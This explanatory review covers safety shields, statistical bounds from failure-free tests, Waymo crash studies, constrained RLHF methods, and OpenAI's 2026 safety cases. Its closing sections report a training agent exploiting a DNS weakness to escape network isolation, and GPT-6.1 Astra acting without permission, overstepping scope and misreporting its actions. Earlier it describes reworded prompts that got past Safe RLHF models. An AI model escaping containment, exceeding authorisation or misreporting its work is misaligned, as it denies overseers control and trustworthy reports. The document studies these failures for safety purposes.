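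Four of the researchers returned to the first of these difficulties in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025). Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues state that shields usually turn out to be unrealizable, and they developed a way to find short explanations of why. In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number x each turn and the system chooses a whole number y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 on the next turn, and if x is at least 2, y must be below x on the same turn. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system has no valid second move, because no whole number is above 1 and below 2.

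They apply the same idea to a drone in turbulent wind. In one explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the assumed wind is too strong for any shield to prevent a crash. In another, the wind reverses direction once the drone has recovered. A designer might reasonably exclude such sudden reversals, but the guarantee then holds only while the real wind behaves as assumed.

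Explanations in which the environment follows a fixed plan are quick to find. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster of two methods searched 100 steps ahead in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. When the environment could react to the system, searching only ten steps ahead took between six minutes and an hour and a half.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) also worked on robots among unknown obstacles. They compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as obstacles come into view. Their shield treats any area the robot has not yet seen as unsafe. They prove that, with this rule, the robot always has a permitted action, and they report no safety violations in their simulations. This deals with obstacles beyond the sensor's range, but the shield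 still relies on the robot detecting those within it.

Neither study repeats the lidar experiment, and no independent replication appears to have been published. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory of realizability to systems whose transition probabilities are uncertain. Its theorem requires that, for all transition probabilities the model allows, every action the shield permits leads only to states where the shield permits at least one action.

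## What failure-free tests can establish

Kim and colleagues ran one of their shield settings for 500 episodes without a failure, but a formal check then showed that it could fail. A failure-free test still gives an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail, and this bound is easy to calculate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a policy fails on each run with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95 per cent confidence

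p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

The two-route robot collides on 1 per cent of its trips along the short route. It has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 of these trips without a collision, and that record would only show that its collision rate is below 3 per cent. Testers need 299 collision-free trips to show a rate below 1 per cent, and 500 to show a rate below about 0.6 per cent. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million.

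If the robot collides during the test, testers need more trips to show that the collision rate is below 1 per cent: 473 in total with one collision, and 628 with two. This calculation requires the number of failed runs, which benchmarks that publish only an average cost do not report.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a policy with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the tested policy's failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew before the test.

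### The miles needed to demonstrate safe driving

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a run. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, then n clean miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

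The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to show an improvement when some failures do occur. Let λ₀ be the human failure rate per mile and λ the fleet's lower rate. In n miles the fleet has about nλ failures, with a standard deviation of √(nλ), while human drivers would have nλ₀. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, the difference has to be about 2.49 standard deviations, so

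n = λ (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ))²

The table gives their results, with the human rate per 100 million miles at the head of each column.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
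| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Over those 11 billion miles, the test fleet would be involved in about 99 deaths. If the cars were only 5 per cent better than people, the required distance would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the safety of their cars by test-driving alone before selling them. They add that even these distances are optimistic, because the human death rate is uncertain and has been falling since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

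*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises calculations of this kind for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is correct for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the fleet's death rate were 90 per cent lower than theirs, the formula would give a requirement of about 70 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the approximation only when more than 30 failures are expected.

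### Crash rates of driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock did this work, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers without a driver. Waymo's published mileage for its five operating areas totals 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, so researchers can now measure outcomes that they could not measure ten years ago.

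The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo that took another approach, counting insurance claims. The table compares these two studies with Waymo's latest figures.

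| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (95% interval 60–75%) |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Human drivers in general | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Human drivers of new cars with driver assistance | 86% and 90% fewer |
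| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Average human drivers in the areas where it operates | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment |

Teoh and colleagues first had to make the crash data for driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The team read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars met or might meet that standard, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

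The judgement is subjective, but the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate, which implies 203 crashes, only if the team had wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308. The mix of cities also makes little difference. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction from 68 to 67 per cent.

The results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower, but with only 25 crashes, the true reduction could be from about 4 to 58 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes.

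None of the crashes was fatal, but this does not show that the cars cause fewer deaths than people do. The zero-failure bound for 50 million miles is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while the human rate in the study was 2.2. At that rate, human drivers would have a 33 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound below the human rate.

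Waymo's own figures are stronger evidence on serious crashes. The company reports a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts 58. A count that low would be unlikely if the true reduction were less than about 87 per cent. This calculation treats the company's estimate of the human rate as exact. The figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not settle the question about deaths.

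Many driverless cars are empty, which further complicates injury comparisons. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe crashes of several companies' driverless cars and found that 28 per cent caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. The figure was 44 per cent when the driverless car had passengers.

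Jang also compared the types of crash, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This agrees in direction with *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

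Even without a proof, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. But the studies evaluate the whole service, including remote staff who assist the cars, so they are not evidence for any particular training method. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to other companies or to new cities. They also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can crash less often than that average without being "safe".

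### When a clean record misleads

The zero-failure bound assumes independent runs, a fixed policy, test conditions like those in deployment, and a detector that catches every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, the real failure rate can be far above the bound.

Runs are not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose the floor of a building is wet in one week out of a hundred, and a robot always collides on a wet floor and never on a dry one. Its long-run collision rate is 1 per cent. If collisions were independent, a test of 299 trips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if all the trips take place in a single week, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of passing, because the test samples only that week's floor. The engineers would need to spread the trips over many weeks to learn about wet floors.

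Retraining breaks the assumption that the policy is fixed. Wagner and colleagues saw policies that had almost eliminated violations become unsafe again later in training, so a failure-free test of one version does not guarantee that the next is safe. For the same reason, Kalra and Paddock say it would take many millions of miles to verify that a change to a car had improved it. If engineers restart the test after every failure and their repairs have no effect, even a policy that fails on 1 per cent of runs will eventually complete 299 in a row without failing.

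Choosing the best of several training runs has a similar effect. Suppose a team trains 20 policies from different random seeds, each with a true collision rate of 1 per cent, and tests each one 299 times. The chance that at least one policy has no collisions is 64 per cent. If the team deploys that policy and quotes a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the claim is unjustified. The simplest remedy is to choose a policy first and then test it on 299 new runs. The team could also allow for the choice among 20 by requiring 597 collision-free runs per policy. Miller and colleagues, who also used test results to select their networks, reported 100 trials without a violation in each scenario. That puts the rate below 3 per cent only if those trials played no part in the selection.

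Distribution shift can raise the failure rate even if the policy stays the same. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a limit of 0.6 per cent becomes 6 per cent. The test gives no limit for situations it never included. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a driver during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the 64 crashes give no direct information about driving there.

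In one severe case, Kim and colleagues ran a policy without its lidar readings, and its collision rate rose from 3 to 78 per cent even though its network had not changed. A test with working sensors would not have shown how the policy behaves when those sensors fail.

An adversary can produce the worst possible shift. In the same task, an obstacle could stand between two lidar beams, where the shield would not detect it. If this happened by chance on one trip in 10,000, a test of 500 random trips would have a 95 per cent chance of including no such trip. An adversary who knew the beam angles could put an obstacle there on every trip.

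Testers also have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. A simulator can record every collision, but researchers studying crashes on real roads depend on reports. Jang used a language model to judge from the companies' written accounts which crashes people would have reported to the police. For 512 crashes, a separate field in the data named a police agency, yet the model rated 240 of them as not reportable. In 237 of those 240, the written account did not mention the police.

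The definition of a failure can also mislead. When Jang counted every crash in which a vehicle was towed, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. But companies also tow driverless cars with little damage if the cars cannot resume driving by themselves. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

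Teoh and colleagues avoided some of these problems by counting every recorded airbag deployment, whether or not the written account mentioned it. But their percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, and they judged only 159 reportable. If they undercounted Waymo's driverless crashes in the same proportion, the reduction would be 64 per cent instead of 68.

### Comparisons and counterexamples

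Showing that a method lowers a failure rate takes much less data than showing that the remaining rate is tiny. In tests by Kim and colleagues, one policy collided in about 15 of 500 runs without a shield and in none of 500 with it. If the shield had no effect, each of those 15 collisions would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of all 15 occurring without the shield would be ½ to the power of 15, or about 1 in 33,000. This is very strong evidence that the shield reduces collisions in that task, but the 500 collision-free runs only put the remaining rate below 0.6 per cent.

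One collision is enough to show that a system can violate a specification such as "the robot never collides", but no number of collision-free runs can prove that it never will. Tests designed to find failures are therefore useful even if they are too unrealistic for estimating how often failures occur in use.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator built partly for this purpose and reports a test of the planning software from Autoware Universe, a self-driving system. The software was given perfect information about its surroundings, but over about 6,000 episodes it crashed once every 240 miles on average, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. These crashes show that the planner can fail even without perception errors. The crash rate is less certain because it depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

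### Statistical evidence and proof

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock to argue that a purely statistical guarantee would take an unrealistic amount of data. They want a formal proof instead, and extend the shield approach to policies that learn from images. An object detector finds the position of every object relevant to safety. A shield derived from a machine-checked proof then replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. In four simulated environments, the agent never entered an unsafe state during training.

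Their theorem guarantees that every state is safe if four assumptions hold:

1. The detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance.
2. The system starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available.
3. The model of the surroundings covers everything that can happen.
4. A simplified model of the controller covers everything the agent can do.

The first of these assumptions, which Hunt and colleagues call mild, is hard to establish for a real camera. A robot that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour. To keep the chance of a detection error below 1 per cent per hour, the detector may fail on no more than about one image in 3.6 million. Under the zero-failure bound, engineers would need about 11 million independent test images without an error to show this. They could collect those images without risking a collision, unlike in test-driving. But the robot's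 guarantee would still depend on a statistical test, and the test images would have to resemble what the robot sees in use. Hunt and colleagues trained their detector on artificial images made from one picture of each object and one background.

Others argue that a system should be judged by its record in real use. Smart Cities Dive reported that after the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, the head of an association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. IIHS president David Harkey was more cautious. In the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he called the cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but said current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

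This argument is convincing for failures that are common enough to count. Proving that Waymo's cars crash less often than people would require a model of how everyone else on the road behaves, while crash records make the comparison possible without one. But such records exist only because the public has already shared the road with the cars. Kalra and Paddock anticipated this problem and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

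Crash records are of little use for a failure that would be unacceptable even once in a billion miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure is rarer than that would take 3 billion miles without it, all on unchanged software. That is about 11 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver across all software versions. A proof can cover failures this rare if the model it relies on is right.

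Engineers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build one without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

Suppose a robot either never collides or collides on 1 per cent of trips, and engineers who have studied its design consider the first possibility nine times as likely as the second. After 299 trips without a collision, the probability that the robot is the kind that collides falls from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the engineers had started out considering the two possibilities equally likely, the same trips would have left that probability at 4.7 per cent. A proof about the design can justify the higher starting confidence, but only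 to the extent that the engineers have reason to trust its assumptions.

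## Safety constraints in language-model training

No sensor detects a harmful answer from a language model the way a contact sensor detects a robot's collisions. Developers who want to constrain harm therefore have to learn a cost function from human judgements before they can set a limit on it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe *Safe RLHF* as the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback on language models. The work is now dated, since they trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on the first version of LLaMA, and only on single-turn questions and answers. But later methods still build on their objective.

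### How Safe RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each episode has one state, the prompt, and one action, the full response.

A single ranking forces the people doing the comparing to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does, and is far more harmful. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately:

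1. The current model writes three to six responses to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime and self-harm.
3. The crowdworkers rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
4. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each response a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
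5. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, and also from the safety labels. The labels fix the zero point, so a positive cost means "harmful". A cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted probability of 88 per cent that the response is harmful.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on a constrained problem. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), it is

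maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt from the training distribution, y is the model's response and d is the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian, the method that raises the weight on cost while the policy is over budget. A further penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from.

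Dai and colleagues first wrote a much stricter constraint, which required C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y. They replaced it with a constraint on the average of C because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all possible responses.

### Results over three rounds

The team ran the whole procedure three times, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set.

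Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Dai and colleagues show the rates for the first two rounds only in a chart, but they describe how the cost model scored each round. The first round clearly lowered the cost of responses, the second reduced the number with a positive cost, and the third mainly made responses more helpful while most stayed harmless. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, so it had not become safe by refusing everything.

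This is a large improvement, but three rounds of new prompts and labels also contributed to it. Two comparisons come closer to isolating the constraint method's effect. In the first round, ordinary RLHF with a single ranking improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the results depend on how closely its judgments of harm match people's.

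*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text, using the same alternating updates. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO addresses the same constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

A model that satisfies the constraint can still give harmful answers. The cost model may score harm incorrectly, the limit applies only to an average over training prompts, and users may send prompts unlike those used in training. Fixing any two of these problems would not fix the third.

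### Errors in the learned cost

In tests, the cost models for the three rounds classified 96, 85 and 86 per cent of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The third model's 14 per cent error rate was almost six times the final rate of harmful responses, so the team needed human labels to measure that final rate. Crowdworkers also disagreed about safety, with an agreement rate of 66.53 per cent. This was higher than the 61.65 per cent for a single combined ranking, but whether many responses counted as safe still depended on who judged them.

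A cost model can also classify every response correctly and still get the average cost wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that models of this type learn an order, while a constraint on expected cost depends on absolute values. Suppose 90 of 100 responses have a true cost of −1 and the other ten, which are seriously harmful, have a true cost of 20. The true average is 1.1, which exceeds a limit of 0. If the cost model gives the ten harmful responses a cost of only 2, it still ranks them as worse and labels them harmful, but its average is −0.7, so the constraint appears to hold.

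Comparisons between responses do little to correct this mistake, because they barely distinguish bad responses from catastrophic ones. A cost difference of 3 already predicts that people will choose the safer response 95 per cent of the time, and a difference of 21 raises this only to almost 100 per cent.

Li and colleagues change the training so that an unsafe example must score above zero by a margin δ before the model treats it as clearly unsafe. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail than ordinary training does, but not that the new tail matches the true one, so a developer who chooses too small a margin will still underestimate the average cost. They report better safety and reward than competing methods on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how well the method works for language.

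### An average that hides one kind of prompt

Suppose that the cost model is perfect and assigns a cost of −4 to every harmless response and 6 to every harmful one. The cost limit is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. One prompt in 20 asks about medication doses, and the language model answers 60 per cent of these harmfully.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Harmful responses | Average cost |
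|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 5% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 95% | 0% | −4.0 |
| All prompts | 100% | 3% | −3.7 |

The model is well within the limit. If every answer about medication were harmful, the average would be −3.5, which would still meet the limit. The multiplier would be falling, so training would put less weight on harm.

The warehouse cart's budget also limited only average cost, but collision costs are never negative. A learned cost is negative for harmless responses, so each one offsets some of the cost of harmful responses. With these numbers, a limit of 0 would allow 40 per cent of responses to be harmful, and a limit of −3 would allow 10 per cent. A developer could set a separate limit for medication prompts, but would first have to think of that category.

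### Prompts that training did not include

This model met the constraint only for the mix of prompts used in training. If a pharmacy installs it on its website and half the questions there concern doses, 30 per cent of its responses will be harmful and the average cost will be −1, well over the limit.

Users can also look for weaknesses deliberately. *Safe RLHF* reports that researchers who attacked its models often succeeded by changing the wording of a request. The second-round model answered no when asked directly whether restricting access to education was beneficial, but when asked to explain the advantages of restricting it, the model praised smaller classes and better-motivated students. The first-round model refused to judge people by race but wrote a computer program that did so when asked.

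The third-round model handled these examples properly, which shows that training can repair known failures. The evaluation included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so the final figure of 2.45 per cent covers some hostile prompts. But the researchers had designed those attacks against the two earlier models. Someone who studied the third model could look for new attacks, and the figure does not put a limit on how often those would succeed.

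### High-confidence constraints

Safe RLHF comes with no proof that the trained model meets even the average constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training and uses them for a final test:

1. It trains a candidate model under a constraint that is stricter than the real one. The extra margin allows for chance errors and for the fact that training checks the same data repeatedly, which makes its own estimates too optimistic.
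2. The candidate answers the m reserved prompts, and the cost model scores each answer.
3. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost, which is the sample average plus t · s / √m. Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t depends on the chosen error probability δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

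The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not return a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.1, at most one run in ten would return a model over the limit, but this does not mean that at most one response in ten is harmful. The expected cost is the average cost that the learned cost model assigns to responses, over prompts from the same distribution as the reserved ones. The proof also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless rare responses have enormous costs.

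The model that fails on medication would pass easily. With 4,000 reserved prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on its average is −3.7 + 1.28 × 1.7 / √4,000, or about −3.67, against a limit of −3. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not expose the failures on medication. Chittepu and colleagues say the guarantee can weaken if the prompts change after deployment, including when users rephrase requests to evade detection. They leave this problem to future work.

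Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well but change an average of −2 to 3. Unless something else sets the zero point, the requirement that average cost be at most 0 has no definite meaning in terms of harm, even if it is met with high confidence.

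The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1, and every returned model met the limit. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent, just enough to support the claim, but these runs were not independent because they resampled the same data. On a larger model, the researchers tried five limits once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both experiments used the learned cost to judge success, so neither could reveal a mistake in the cost model. In a separate check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, and rated the rest as ties. With so few prompts, this result is only suggestive.

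According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, which could make it harder for many very safe answers to offset a few dangerous ones. The paper's own method, LARA, adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. Both methods still depend on an accurate cost signal.

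### Why the shield proof does not carry over

A shield keeps a robot from touching a wall because its designers can define "touching the wall" and put limits on everything the robot might do next. Language-model developers have no equivalent way to define harmful language or to limit everything a model might write next.

No agreed formula defines "harmful". *Safe RLHF* makes a serious attempt with 14 categories, but one of them is "controversial topics, politics", and a student may need to discuss politics. A safety model would also have to cover what people do with an answer and how every connected tool responds. A locksmith and a burglar can get the same explanation of how locks work, and a user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones.

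Refusing is the nearest equivalent of full braking, since a model can always refuse. But a refusal can still be harmful. When the first-round model was asked for the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer and then discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns.

A developer could check every response with the cost model and send only those with a cost of 0 or less. This would enforce the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up, and if the check always ran, it would be easy to prove that every response sent met the constraint. But the constraint would apply to the cost model's output, so a harmful response that the model wrongly scored at 0 or less would still be sent, much as the robot's shield missed an obstacle between two lidar beams.

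Proofs are more promising for narrower properties. Suppose a company uses an agent to book travel. The company can require that the agent call only the search and booking tools, and that a person approve any payment above £500. A shield can check each call against these rules. If the shield works correctly and no call can bypass it, no forbidden call takes effect, whatever the user writes. The agent can still book a ticket under £500 to the wrong city, because the rules do not cover destinations.

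Isolation from the internet is another requirement that engineers can state precisely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training inside restricted environments on computers cut off from the internet. The company says it relies heavily on such measures because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as people intend.

Requiring the network to be isolated did not ensure that it was. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* states that in October the evaluators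 METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. To prove that the network was isolated, OpenAI would have to account for every route out of it, including those its designers had overlooked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the turn to safety cases

An agent's scope is harder to specify than a list of permitted tools because it depends on what the user meant to allow. Developers therefore test whether agents stay within scope. In September 2026, after such tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe,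 and misreported what it had done. It did worse on honesty and scope than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but neither Rai nor Mint gives failure rates that would show how much worse.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said the balance between persistence and staying in scope was hard to find, and that OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the regression. The case shows that a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces, and that internal tests can catch this before release. Because the cause was still unknown, the case is not evidence for or against constrained training. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

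Tests do not catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks encountered failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned those failures into new tests and then restored limited access.

OpenAI next proposed requiring a safety case before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about tool permissions for one step and a failure-free test for another. Reviewers can challenge each step and its assumptions.

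On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers would submit a safety case before a training run, and several senior managers, each able to veto the run, would review it. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. The safety case would rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers' measures would include not rewarding agents that cheat on their tasks and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, so soft constraints would be one part of the safety case.

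OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by employees or customers.

Singh reports that OpenAI resumed that training on 1 October with additional safeguards. By 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release.
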